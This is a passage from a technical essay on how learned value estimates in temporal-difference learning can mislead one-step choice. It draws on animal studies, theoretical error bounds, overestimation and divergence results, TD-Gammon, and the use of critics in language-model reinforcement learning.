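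Some evidence fits the model. *Disordered gambling* cites recordings from animals that gave themselves cocaine, in which dopamine rose both at the cue and at the drug. The dopamine response to juice, by contrast, disappears once the juice is expected. The paper describes the tests in humans as less conclusive.

If cocaine always produces a positive error, as in the model, an animal should also learn about a new cue when an older cue already predicts the cocaine. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in rats in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* (2007) and found that the older cue blocked learning about the new one. This is evidence against an error that learning can never cancel, but it doesn't rule out a drug that makes the reward seem larger, like the version above that settles at 11, because learning can cancel that error.

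Gambling is another difficulty, since it can become addictive without a drug acting on the dopamine system. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* suggests that unpredictable rewards have a similar effect, because learning can't eliminate every prediction error. In a TD learner, however, the positive and negative errors from random rewards average out, so the estimate fluctuates around the true value and doesn't keep rising. The article therefore adds a separate effect of dopamine on motivation.

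## A value estimate depends on a policy, a horizon and a goal

Even without drugs or faulty learning, a value estimate can mislead the agent that uses it. In the three-state example, the value of 8.1 for state A is a prediction of what the agent will get if it goes on at every state, discounts by 0.9 per step, and finds the same rewards as in training. Premise 3 of the argument, that the estimate still applies when the agent uses it, requires all these conditions to hold.

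### The policy

In *Temporal-Difference Learning*, Sutton and Barto use a walk beside a cliff to show how values depend on the policy. On a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, the agent has to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the ten squares in between are the cliff. Every ordinary step has a reward of −1. A step into the cliff has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are not discounted, and the agent explores by moving in a random direction 10% of the time.

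They compare Q-learning with SARSA, which is named after the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action. The two methods differ only in the target of the update. Q-learning uses the highest estimate available in the next state, while SARSA uses Q(s′, a′), the estimate for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next, even if that action is random. Q-learning therefore estimates the value of a move if the agent behaves perfectly from then on, while SARSA estimates its value if the agent keeps exploring.

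Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps. SARSA learns to cross along the top of the grid, which takes 17 steps, but it scores better during training, at roughly −25 per run against roughly −50 for Q-learning. One move in ten is random, and a quarter of random moves go down, so the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping off the cliff from each of the ten squares above it. The chance of falling is therefore 22% per crossing, and with a penalty of 100 per fall, the expected penalty is about 22. SARSA's detour adds four steps but avoids nearly all of that penalty.

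Each method's estimates are right for a different kind of later behaviour. Q-learning's are right if the agent stops exploring, and SARSA's are right if it keeps making random moves. Once exploration stops, SARSA's agent wastes four steps per run. For a square on the edge, Q-learning's estimate is minus the number of steps left to the goal, with no allowance for the risk of a fall. An estimate based on faultless later behaviour will be too high wherever only faultless behaviour prevents a disaster.

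An estimate for the wrong policy is still useful. An agent that knows the exact values under some policy and makes one-step choices with them does at least as well as that policy from every state, but it may not do as well as possible. Suppose state B in the three-state example also has an exit, with a reward of 0, and the old policy takes the exits at both A and B. Under that policy, the values of A, B and C are 2, 0 and 10. One-step choice corrects the mistake at B, because continuing to C is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. At A, however, the agent compares 2 with 0.9 × 0 and exits, because the value of B is still based on the old policy, which exits there with a reward of 0.

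Once the agent has re-estimated B at 9, going on from A is worth 8.1 and the agent stops exiting. Many learning methods work in this way, alternating between improving the policy and re-estimating the values, so the estimates tend to lag behind the behaviour they are supposed to predict. (Critics in language-model training have the same problem, since the policy they judge keeps changing.)

### The horizon

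The discount factor determines how much of the future an estimate includes. Take a loss of 1,000 that comes 500 steps from now:

| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | The loss counts as | Delay at which a loss of 1,000 counts for less than 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | almost 0 | 66 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 6.6 | 688 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 606 | 6,905 steps |

Now suppose an action brings an immediate gain of 10 and causes this loss. An agent with γ = 0.99 values the action at 10 − 6.6 = +3.4 and takes it if the alternative is worth 0. An agent with γ = 0.999 values it at about −596 and refuses. Both agents may know their value functions exactly. They choose differently because they discount the later loss at different rates, and more training wouldn't change that.

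The effective horizon is the sum of all the discount weights, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 100, the same as 100 steps without discounting. Rewards after the first 100 steps still have 37% of the total weight, so the horizon isn't a cut-off, but rewards after the first 500 have only 0.7%. The horizon can also be understood as an expected lifetime, because the agent chooses as an undiscounted agent would if every step had a 1% chance of being the last.

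The effective horizon that a discount factor γ gives depends on how long each step lasts. At ten decisions a second, a γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of ten seconds, while at one decision a day it gives more than three months. Designers also have reasons to keep γ low that are unrelated to how much anyone cares about the future. With a longer horizon, more chance events affect each return, learning usually takes longer, and errors in the estimates can do more harm. So the horizon may be shorter than the people affected would choose. An agent can't simply switch to a longer horizon later, because the stored number doesn't show when the rewards will come. An agent that used several discount factors, as the dopamine neurons recorded by Masset and colleagues do, would have more information about that timing.

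Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies motivation in the brain, suspects that the brain's value signal predicts the next reward, whenever that comes, rather than the sum of future rewards. In ordinary TD learning, the target for each estimate is the reward plus the discounted next estimate. In Byrnes's model, the target is the reward alone if something innately good or bad has just happened, and the next estimate otherwise. In Go, where the only reward is the result, it makes no difference which one the agent learns to predict. But suppose one option leads to three rewards of 1 in a row and another to a single reward of 2. Without discounting, predicting the sum gives them values of 3 and 2, while predicting the next reward gives them values of 1 and 2.

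The evidence for this is weak. Byrnes points out that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad as one that hurts for 20. He accepts that a predictor of summed reward could also produce this effect, given a more complicated reward function, and that the brain may do something in between.

The proposal matters here because a predictor of the next reward seems to have no foresight beyond that reward. Byrnes imagines a jelly bean that tastes good now but will cause a monster to bite off your arm tomorrow. He argues that people would refuse it because they think about tomorrow, and the value predictor evaluates that thought along with the jelly bean. He explains long-range planning similarly. A month contains about ten million steps of 0.3 seconds, but people don't need ten million holidays to learn to plan one a month ahead, because they already have the holiday in mind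 while planning. If he is right, a person's foresight depends heavily on what they think of, and a stored value can't replace that thinking.

### The goal

A value estimate is a single number, so it doesn't record why a state was good. A rat's estimate for a lever might be high because the lever brings food, water or warmth. If the rat stops wanting food, it can't tell from the number alone whether to stop pressing the lever.

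Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested this in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet and got another kind for free. The experimenters then made the rats averse to one of the two kinds by pairing it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. They then gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

The final test had to be run without pellets so that no rat ever pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets they used to work for still pressed less than the others. A simple TD learner lowers its estimate for the lever only when pressing turns out worse than expected, so if the rats had relied on stored values, it shouldn't have mattered which kind of pellet had become unpleasant. The rats that pressed less apparently combined the facts that the lever produces this pellet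 and that this pellet is now unpleasant, which is a simple form of look-ahead.

Long training can remove this flexibility. Byrnes, in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, mentions a 1982 study by Adams in which heavily trained rats kept pressing after the food had lost its value. In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an explanation with two systems, one that looks ahead through a model of the task and one that reads stored values. Each system tracks the uncertainty of its estimates, and the more certain one controls the action. Early in training, look-ahead has the advantage because it makes better use of limited experience. Stored values become reliable more slowly, but reading them avoids the errors that build up when the brain works through a long chain of consequences. With enough practice, stored values take over and the animal acts out of habit. This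 is sensible while the world stays the same, but nothing guarantees that the goal the values were learned for still applies when they take control.

### Two strategies in the same person

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced what is now called the two-step task to separate the two strategies in people. Seventeen people played about 200 rounds each. In each round, they first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own second stage 70% of the time and to the other symbol's stage the rest of the time. At the second stage, they chose between two more options, each with some chance of paying money. These chances drifted slowly, so the players had to keep learning.

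Rounds with an unusual transition are the informative ones. Suppose a player picks the first symbol, lands in the second symbol's stage and wins. A player who repeats winning choices will pick the first symbol again, but a player who uses a model of the task will switch, because the second symbol is more likely to lead back to that stage. If the win raises the estimated value of the stage by 0.2, the second symbol's value rises by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the first's by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

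The players used both strategies. In a model that combined them, the median weight was 61% for stored values and 39% for look-ahead, but the weights varied a lot between people. The exact split is not necessarily a fixed fact about the brain. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* cites earlier work showing that the original task gave players no incentive to look ahead, and describes a newer version that rewards looking ahead more. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* also found a mixture when people with alcohol use disorder did the task.

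Daw and colleagues also scanned the players' brains. Activity in the ventral striatum, which receives a lot of dopamine, reflected both stored values and look-ahead, although they had expected it to follow the prediction errors of a learner with stored values only. It reflected look-ahead more strongly in the players who relied on it more. The scans measured blood oxygen, which is only indirect evidence about dopamine. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, measured dopamine directly in rats and found something similar. After the rats had eaten their fill, a cue for food triggered less dopamine release, even though the rats hadn't yet experienced the cue together with food they no longer wanted. So an apparent TD error in the brain may include the results of look-ahead, or at least an adjustment for current needs.

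### The salt experiment

In the experiments with pellets, the rats had learned from experience that the food had become unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested rats that had no experience of the new value. Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The rats found this disgusting. After at least 50 pairings, they turned away from the lever when it appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

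The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that produce an intense appetite for salt, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, they presented the lever without any salt water. The first time it appeared that day, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pushed it down over ten times as often as on any previous day, even though they had only ever found the salt water disgusting. They behaved as before towards a lever that predicted sugar water, and they kept ignoring one that predicted nothing. After several days with free access to salt, the rats lost most of their interest in the salt lever.

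Unsurprisingly, the salt itself became rewarding. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the taste of salt lowers the activity of dopamine neurons in rats below its normal level, but causes large peaks when the rats are short of sodium. A TD learner could learn from this new reward after tasting the salt, but the rats in the lever experiment changed their behaviour before tasting it.

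Including the body's sodium level in the description of the state may not be enough. It would make the lever during a salt shortage a different state from the lever on a normal day, but the rats had never been in that state. A TD learner could only guess its value from similar states, and every experience with the lever had been bad. Byrnes raises the possibility that the rats did have some relevant experience. They might have been slightly short of salt at times, with slightly salty food available, and generalised from that. He thinks this is less likely than an innate response to salt, but worth checking.

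Ordinary look-ahead may not be enough either. Byrnes contrasts the result with an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, and neither device worked, only those that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever. Correctly predicting sugar water is of little use if the rat learned its value when it wasn't thirsty.

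Robinson and Berridge conclude that their rats remembered the taste that the lever predicted and re-evaluated it according to their current need. They describe this with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009). In simplified form, the formula adds log κ to the learned reward r, where κ represents the state of the body. If κ is 1, log κ is 0, so a learned reward of −1 stays at −1. If the salt shortage raises κ to 20, the result is about +2. The shift has to be specific to salt, since the other levers became no more attractive. A learner therefore has to store what kind of reward is coming as well as how good it was.

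Byrnes suggests why the thirsty rats failed where the salt-deprived rats succeeded. In his model, the brain predicts bodily events, such as the taste of salt, separately from overall value, and innate circuits evaluate those predictions according to the body's needs. He thinks the bodily predictions don't extend far ahead. The salt arrived as the lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to the dispenser and open a flap. In a related experiment, rats trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but didn't open the flap to get the food. Byrnes acknowledges that the difference between salt and sugar could also explain the contrast.

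### Storing more than a single number

An agent can cope with changing needs by storing a separate value for each kind of reward. In *Reward Bases*, a model of dopamine learning, each kind has its own prediction error, and the agent weights the resulting values according to the state of its body. Suppose a lever predicts one unit of salt. With a weight of −1 for salt, the lever is worth −1. If a shortage changes the weight to 3, the lever is immediately worth 3, though the prediction of one unit hasn't changed. The model can therefore reproduce instant revaluation, which standard TD learning can't. But the agent needs to have tracked the right kinds of reward from the start, and something has to supply the new weight. For salt, evolution may have done both. The separate values still depend on a policy and a discount factor.

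The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, takes the idea further by separating rewards from predictions about where the agent will go. For each pair of states, the agent stores M(s, s′), the expected number of future visits to s′ when starting from s, with later visits discounted. The value of a state is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′)R(s′)

where the sum runs over all states s′, and R(s′) is the expected reward on leaving s′. The agent can learn M by the same kind of update as TD(0), with a visit in place of a reward.

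In the original three-state example, under the policy that always goes on, the entries for A are 1 visit to A, 0.9 to B and 0.81 to C. Only C has a reward, so the value of A is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If the agent learns that C now gives −10, the value of A becomes −8.1 at once, and the agent takes the exit. An ordinary TD learner would need several more passes to carry the change back to A. This difference could explain the result with the pellets. For the salt experiment, the agent would also need to know the new reward for a taste it had only disliked before.

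The successor representation still assumes a policy. Suppose the agent learned M while C gave no reward, and always took the exit at B. The entry in M for visits from B to C is then 0. If a reward of 10 later appears at C, the estimate for B stays at 0, and an agent at A still exits for 2 when it could get 8.1.

It also assumes that the routes between states stay the same. If we add a fourth state, D, after C and move the reward of 10 there, the value of B becomes 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Suppose someone then closes the route from C to D, so that leaving C ends the run with no reward. The agent discovers this on a run that starts at C and corrects the entries for C, but the entries for B still include visits to D. At A, the agent compares the exit's reward of 2 with 0.9 × 8.1 ≈ 7.3, goes on to B, and ends up with nothing.

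Dyna, a method that Sutton developed around 1990, can correct the estimate for B without another visit to B. The agent learns a model of what each action leads to. After every real step, it picks some states and actions from memory, uses the model to predict the results, and updates its stored values as if those results had occurred. In the example, the agent replays the step from B to C, finds that C is now worth 0, and lowers its estimate for B to 0. The next time it is at A, it takes the exit. The agent still makes one-step choices from stored values, but it has used a model to update those values.

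Replay can greatly reduce the number of runs an agent needs to learn a task. Sutton and Barto tested Dyna in a small maze with a reward only at the goal. Without replay, the agent needed about 25 runs to reach nearly optimal performance. With 5 replayed steps after each real one, it needed about 5 runs, and with 50 it needed about 3.

But replay takes time, so an agent that has to choose before it has replayed the right steps will act on the old values. Replay also can't reveal changes that the model doesn't contain. In another of Sutton and Barto's mazes, a shortcut opened after the agent had learned a longer route. The standard Dyna agent never found it. Its model showed a wall where the shortcut was, so more replay made the agent less likely to check. A version with a bonus for actions it hadn't tried for a long time found the shortcut.

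## How errors in value estimates mislead one-step choice

Even if the environment, the goal and the policy stay the same, an agent's value estimates will usually contain errors. Premise 2 is that learning brings the estimates close enough to V*, the optimal value function, for one-step choices to remain good. Plenty of training data doesn't guarantee this, because some errors remain however much data the agent has, and a small error can reduce the agent's total reward by much more than the size of the error.

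### How much a small error can cost

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved a limit on the damage, slightly tightening an earlier result by Dimitri Bertsekas. If every value estimate is within ε of V*, an agent that makes one-step choices loses at most this much of the best possible return, whatever state it starts in:

2γε/(1 − γ)

With errors of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 198.

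To prove the limit above, let L be the largest loss from any state. The agent picks a worse action only if the estimates make it look at least as good as the best one. If each estimate is off by at most ε, that action can be worse by at most 2γε, because the next state's value is discounted by γ. The agent therefore loses at most 2γε through its first choice and at most L from the next state on, discounted by γ. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, which rearranges to the limit.

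A small example reaches this limit. An agent stands at a door, with γ = 0.99. Going through gives a reward of 0 and leads to a room with a reward of 2 at every step forever, which is worth 200. Waiting also gives 0 and leaves the agent at the door. The true value of standing at the door is 0.99 × 200 = 198. Suppose the agent estimates both the door and the room at 199, so one estimate is 1 too high and the other 1 too low. Waiting and going through then look equally good. Waiting once before going through would lose only 1.98, but the agent faces the same tie at every step, so if it always breaks the tie by waiting, it never enters the room and gets nothing.

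This is a worst case because the errors must have their full size and point in opposite directions, and the agent must face a near tie at every step. The agent would lose nothing if all the estimates were 1 too high, since the ranking of its actions would stay the same, or if the best action were always more than 1.98 better than the alternatives. An agent that was still learning would also soon correct itself, because the first wait produces a TD error of 0 + 0.99 × 199 − 199 = −1.99, which lowers the estimate for the door.

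Where the errors occur also matters. In *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*, Van Roy studied a simple approximation that groups states and gives each group one value. He found better guarantees when the fit weights each state by how often the resulting policy visits it.

Singh and Yee cautioned that nobody can calculate ε without knowing V*. A learner can instead calculate d, the largest gap between any state's estimate and the expected reward plus discounted next estimate for the action that looks best there. The estimates are within d/(1 − γ) of V*. Small TD errors are still weak evidence of accurate values, because with d = 1 and γ = 0.99 the bounds allow errors of up to 100 and a loss of up to 19,800.

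A small loss of return can still mean complete failure. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at a goal 100 steps away is worth about 0.00003 at the start, so an agent that never reaches the goal loses almost no return. The theorem also assumes good estimates and doesn't show that learning will produce them.

### Picking the overestimates

Suppose a state has ten actions that are all truly worth 0, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54. The highest averages 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred.

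These ten actions are equally good, so choosing among them does no harm, but the overestimate can mislead the agent one step earlier. If the agent can either move to this state or take an exit with a reward of 1, it compares 1 with an estimate for moving that averages 0.99 × 1.54 ≈ 1.52. It therefore usually moves and gets nothing instead of 1.

Q-learning has this problem because its target uses the highest estimate in the next state, which makes the target too high on average. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes how the error spreads to earlier states as the learner updates them. Suppose a long row of such ten-action states, each leading to the next, where the estimates in each state have new errors of the same size on top of those they inherit. The last state is overestimated by 1.54, and the one before it by 1.54 + 0.99 × 1.54 ≈ 3.06. Far from the end, the overestimate approaches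 1.54/(1 − 0.99) = 154.

If the agent keeps a separate entry for every state and action, enough visits average out the noise, and Q-learning converges to the correct values under standard conditions. A neural network uses the same weights for many states, so some errors can remain however often the agent visits those states. Overestimates tend to be largest where there are many actions or the estimates are poor, which can draw the agent towards the states it has learned least about.

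Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning, from 2010, keeps two sets of estimates that learn from separate experience. It picks an action using one set and takes that action's value from the other. In the example with ten actions, the second set's error doesn't depend on the first set's choice, so the estimate averages the correct value of 0. When the actions differ in value, the method sometimes picks a worse one, so it can underestimate the best action's value.

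Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, applied double Q-learning to DQN, a program that combined Q-learning with a deep neural network and reached human level on many Atari games. They found that DQN substantially overestimated values in some games, even though the games involved no chance. DQN already used an older copy of its network, called a target network, to calculate its targets. In Double DQN, the current network picks the action and the target network evaluates it. The paper describes this as a partial remedy, which makes sense because an older copy is likely to share many of the current network's errors.

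### Estimates that grow without limit

Value estimates can also get worse with every update. Lecture slides by Josiah Hanna of the University of Wisconsin–Madison include an example with two states and a single weight w. The estimated value is w for the first state and 2w for the second. All rewards are 0, so the estimates are correct when w = 0.

Let γ be 0.99 and the step size 0.1, and let w start at 10. Moving from the first state to the second gives a TD error of 0 + 0.99 × 20 − 10 = 9.8, so the learner raises w to 10.98. But this also raises the estimate for the second state to 21.96, so the next TD error for the same move is larger. Each repetition multiplies w by 1.098. After 100 repetitions, w is about 115,000.

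Normally, the agent's next step would prevent this. If the run ends after the second state with a reward of 0, the TD error there is −2w, and the update multiplies w by 0.6. An agent that learns from its own runs makes one update of each kind per run, so w shrinks to 0. For w to grow, the data must produce at least six updates of the first kind for every one of the second.

Such data can come from a policy other than the one being evaluated, and learning from it is then called off-policy learning. If the recorded agent usually took an action in the second state that the evaluated policy never takes, the learner has to ignore those steps, so it rarely corrects the second estimate.

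This failure comes from combining off-policy data, bootstrapping and function approximation, which Sutton and Barto call the "deadly triad". Function approximation here means that the estimates for different states share weights. If they didn't, raising the first estimate would not change the second. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual return, which is 0.

Value estimates can go wrong even when the learner has more than enough weights, as in Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample. The textbook version has seven states and eight weights. All rewards are 0, so setting every weight to 0 gives the correct value in every state. The policy under evaluation always moves to the seventh state, but the data come from a policy that does so only one time in seven and otherwise moves to one of the other six at random.

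The estimate for each of those six states is twice a weight of its own plus one shared weight. The estimate for the seventh is a weight of its own plus twice the shared weight. Raising the shared weight therefore raises the seventh state's estimate by twice as much as the others, as with w and 2w above. Only a seventh of the updates start from the seventh state, where an update would lower the estimate. From the usual starting weights, the estimates grow without limit at any step size. This happens even if the learner uses exact averages over all possible next states instead of samples, so more data wouldn't help.

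Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, showed that Q-learning with a linear approximation diverges on this example but converges with a target network, which computes targets from a separate copy of the estimates. Because the copy changes slowly, raising an estimate doesn't immediately raise the target it is moving towards. But Hanna notes that the simplest and most practical off-policy methods, including Q-learning, generally have no guarantee of convergence or even stability.

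The combination often works in practice. DQN has all three ingredients, including off-policy learning, since it replays steps recorded under earlier versions of its policy. Van Hasselt et al. (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, took the success of several such algorithms as a sign of at least a partial gap in the theory. The triad can therefore cause divergence, depending on the data and the network.

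### More data and longer horizons

Modern algorithms use these remedies, but it is less clear whether the remaining errors shrink with more data. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated robots. The agents learned offline, from a fixed set of recordings rather than by trying actions themselves. The recordings ranged from 1 million steps, the usual size in such research, to 1 billion.

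They chose four tasks that, as far as they knew, no offline method had come close to solving: rearranging eight cubes, solving two sizes of a button puzzle with a robot arm, and walking a humanoid body through a giant maze. They also made the tasks easier in every respect but length. The agents received exact positions instead of camera images, and the recordings covered the relevant situations well, so errors about actions missing from the data should have had little effect.

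None of the four standard methods tested solved all the tasks, even with a billion steps, and all four failed completely on the cubes. The most informative comparison is between two versions of one method, an actor-critic learner that stays close to the recorded behaviour. One version uses one-step TD targets, and the other uses n-step targets, which add up the recorded rewards over the next 25 or 50 steps before relying on a value estimate. The table gives their success rates.

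| Task | One-step, 1 million | One-step, 100 million | n-step, 1 million | n-step, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 17% | 19% | 0% | 71% |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 9% | 14% | 0% | 21% |
| Humanoid maze | 3% | 36% | 1% | 91% |
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the smaller puzzle, the one-step version stayed at 16% when the data grew a thousandfold to a billion steps. The n-step version stayed at 71% on that puzzle and rose to 36% on the larger one.

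Park and colleagues' explanation is that each target includes the error in the next estimate and adds some of its own. They examined this in a simpler task, a combination lock with 256 to 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end, and the data cover all states evenly.

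One-step DQN did worse than 64-step DQN as the lock got longer. Their TD errors were similar, but one-step DQN's value estimates were much further from the true values, and this gap grew with distance from the end. If every target were off by 0.1 in the same direction, the error 4,096 steps from the end would be about 410 with one-step targets and 6.4 with 64-step targets. Both used double Q-learning, so correcting for overestimation didn't solve the problem. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all.

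The lock also leaves little room for error where the estimates are worst. In the first state, the wrong action leaves the agent where it is and adds only one step, while both actions have values of around −4,096, so an error of 0.03% in one of them can reverse the ranking. An agent with fixed estimates would then pick the wrong action every time, like the agent that waits at the door.

This is good, though limited, evidence that more data alone doesn't make one-step TD estimates accurate over long horizons. Park and colleagues tried nine other changes, including networks with up to 591 million parameters, and none helped as much in general as shortening the horizon, though they accept that better settings might exist. A drawback of the n-step version is that its targets assume the recorded actions were close to optimal over those 25 or 50 steps.

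The cube tasks also suggest a second cause, which is that the policy itself is hard to learn. Even with a perfect value function, the agent would still have to learn which actions it rates highest, and the mapping from states and goals to actions gets more complicated as goals get further away. Dividing the policy into one part that picks subgoals and another that carries them out helped on these tasks, while shortening the horizon of the value estimates did not. With a billion steps, an agent that imitated the recordings using this divided policy, with no value estimates, succeeded 27% of the time. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, which shortens the horizon for both the values and the policy, reached 21%.

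The four standard methods did better on easier versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, where they generally improved with more data. So premise 2 can be reasonable for a short task but fail for a longer one of the same kind.

### Why TD-Gammon played well anyway

Approximate values have nevertheless produced strong agents since the early 1990s. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that TD-Gammon's results against some of the world's best backgammon players improved with each version. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games in 1991. Version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

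TD-Gammon's estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, where an ordinary win is worth 1 point, and choosing a master-level move often depends on smaller differences than that. Tesauro explains that the program compares positions only one move apart, which gives the network similar inputs, so its errors are nearly the same and mostly cancel. In the worst case of Singh and Yee's theorem, the errors instead have opposite signs, with one position valued too high and the other too low.

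The training also avoided several of the problems above. TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself, always choosing the move it rated highest, so the data came from its current policy. The number of games it could play was limited only by computing time. An early version with no built-in knowledge of strategy reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games, and adding Tesauro's hand-designed features improved it further. A normal game between people also lasts only 50 to 60 moves, far fewer than the number of steps in Park and colleagues' longest lock.

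The dice also helped by forcing the program into a wide variety of positions and ensuring that even random play eventually ended with a winner. In games without chance, a program that plays only itself may see a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that still looks consistent within that range. Tesauro notes that researchers had found such failures in checkers and Go. The TD errors can then be close to zero because the program never reaches the positions that would reveal the strategy's flaws.

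DQN had some of the same advantages. It learned from its own play in a simulator, where it could lose as many games as it needed to. An agent that has only old recordings, or that must avoid failure, can't correct its value estimates this way.

TD-Gammon's best results relied on search as well as stored values. From version 2.0 on, it searched two moves deep before choosing, though these versions had also trained for much longer. Its remaining mistakes were mostly technical ones in the endgame, where human experts could calculate better moves. Tesauro expected that searching three moves deep would remove many of these mistakes.

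The cancellation of errors also depends on the game. In backgammon, the dice usually give similar positions similar chances of winning. In chess, moving one pawn by one square can turn a winning position into a losing one. A network that rates those two positions almost equally is badly wrong about at least one of them, and the error doesn't cancel when the agent compares them.

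## Learned value estimates in language-model training

In this respect, a language model's answer to a mathematics problem is more like chess than backgammon, because a few wrong words can ruin a solution that was going well. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, describe an answer in which the model wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution. At that step, the model's chance of reaching the right final answer fell by 99 percentage points, but the learned value estimate rose by 4 points.

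### A single reward at the end

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The state is the question plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The reward is 1 after the last token if the final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. With no discounting, the value of a partial answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

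Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard method, estimates this probability with a critic, usually a second copy of the language model that outputs one number instead of a next token. PPO then makes each token more or less likely according to its advantage, an estimate of how much better that token was than the model's average choice at that point.

PPO calculates a token's advantage by adding up the TD errors from that token onwards. Each error's weight is multiplied by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, for every token of delay. At λ = 0, only the first TD error counts, so the model learns from the kind of immediate signal that the argument about foresight describes. At λ = 1, the critic's later estimates cancel out, and the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's estimate just before the token.

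Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly until a single mistaken token cuts it to 10%. The chance stays at 10% until the final answer, which is wrong. The table shows the advantages calculated with a perfectly accurate critic, and those calculated without a critic by subtracting the model's average success rate on the question from the reward.

| Training | Each token before the mistake | The mistake | Tokens after it |
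|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, λ = 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 in total |
| Critic, λ = 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 each |
| No critic | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 each |

At λ = 1, the correct tokens before the mistake also get an advantage of −0.6. But 60% of the answers that start this way succeed and give the same tokens +0.4, so their average advantage is zero. Errors in the critic shift the advantages of all possible next tokens equally, so they also average out and mainly make the updates noisier. At lower λ, these errors can also push the updates in the wrong direction.

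### Why many developers drop the critic

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no critic. It samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in the correct answers gets an advantage of +1.73, and every token in the wrong ones gets −0.58.

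Training without a critic gives a correct step in a failed answer as much blame as the mistake that ruined it, but it takes fewer computing resources. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that a full-sized critic doubles the memory that training needs. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison add in *LE CRITIQUE* (2026) that critics complicate the engineering, and that methods without a critic often outperform those with an inaccurate one.

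Without a critic, nothing in the training predicts the final reward from a partial answer, so the argument from TD learning doesn't apply. The group average estimates only the value of the question. The model learns from complete outcomes, as in Monte Carlo learning, so bad value estimates for partial answers can't distort its training, although it can still learn reward hacking. In PPO, the critic's value estimates shape the model's policy during training, but the model normally generates answers without the critic.

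It is less clear how the leading companies train their current models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described training with PPO and a critic in papers from 2020 to 2023, and DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model made critic-free training popular. These companies may train differently now. Venkatraman and his co-authors work at or with Mistral AI, but their experiments use small open models and don't show how Mistral trains its products. The results below may therefore not apply to any particular frontier model.

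The case against critics may also depend on the choice of λ. According to Venkatraman and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1 paper compared only 0.95 and 1 for long answers. At 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of 0.6%. Venkatraman and colleagues tried 0.999888, which leaves the final reward with 40% of its weight at the start of an 8,192-token answer. Averaged over two runs, this worked clearly better than λ = 1 on a set of reasoning tasks. Value estimates may therefore help when training relies on them only a little, even if heavy reliance does harm.

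### Checking critics against real continuations

Researchers can check a language model's critic by returning the model to a partial answer and sampling many continuations. The share that succeed is an estimate of the true value. *VinePPO* (2024) reported that critics are often inaccurate and replaced them during training with the average result of several such continuations. These averages are correct in expectation but require a lot of computation. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calculated that with four continuations per step, VinePPO needs 4.3 times as much computation per training iteration as PPO.

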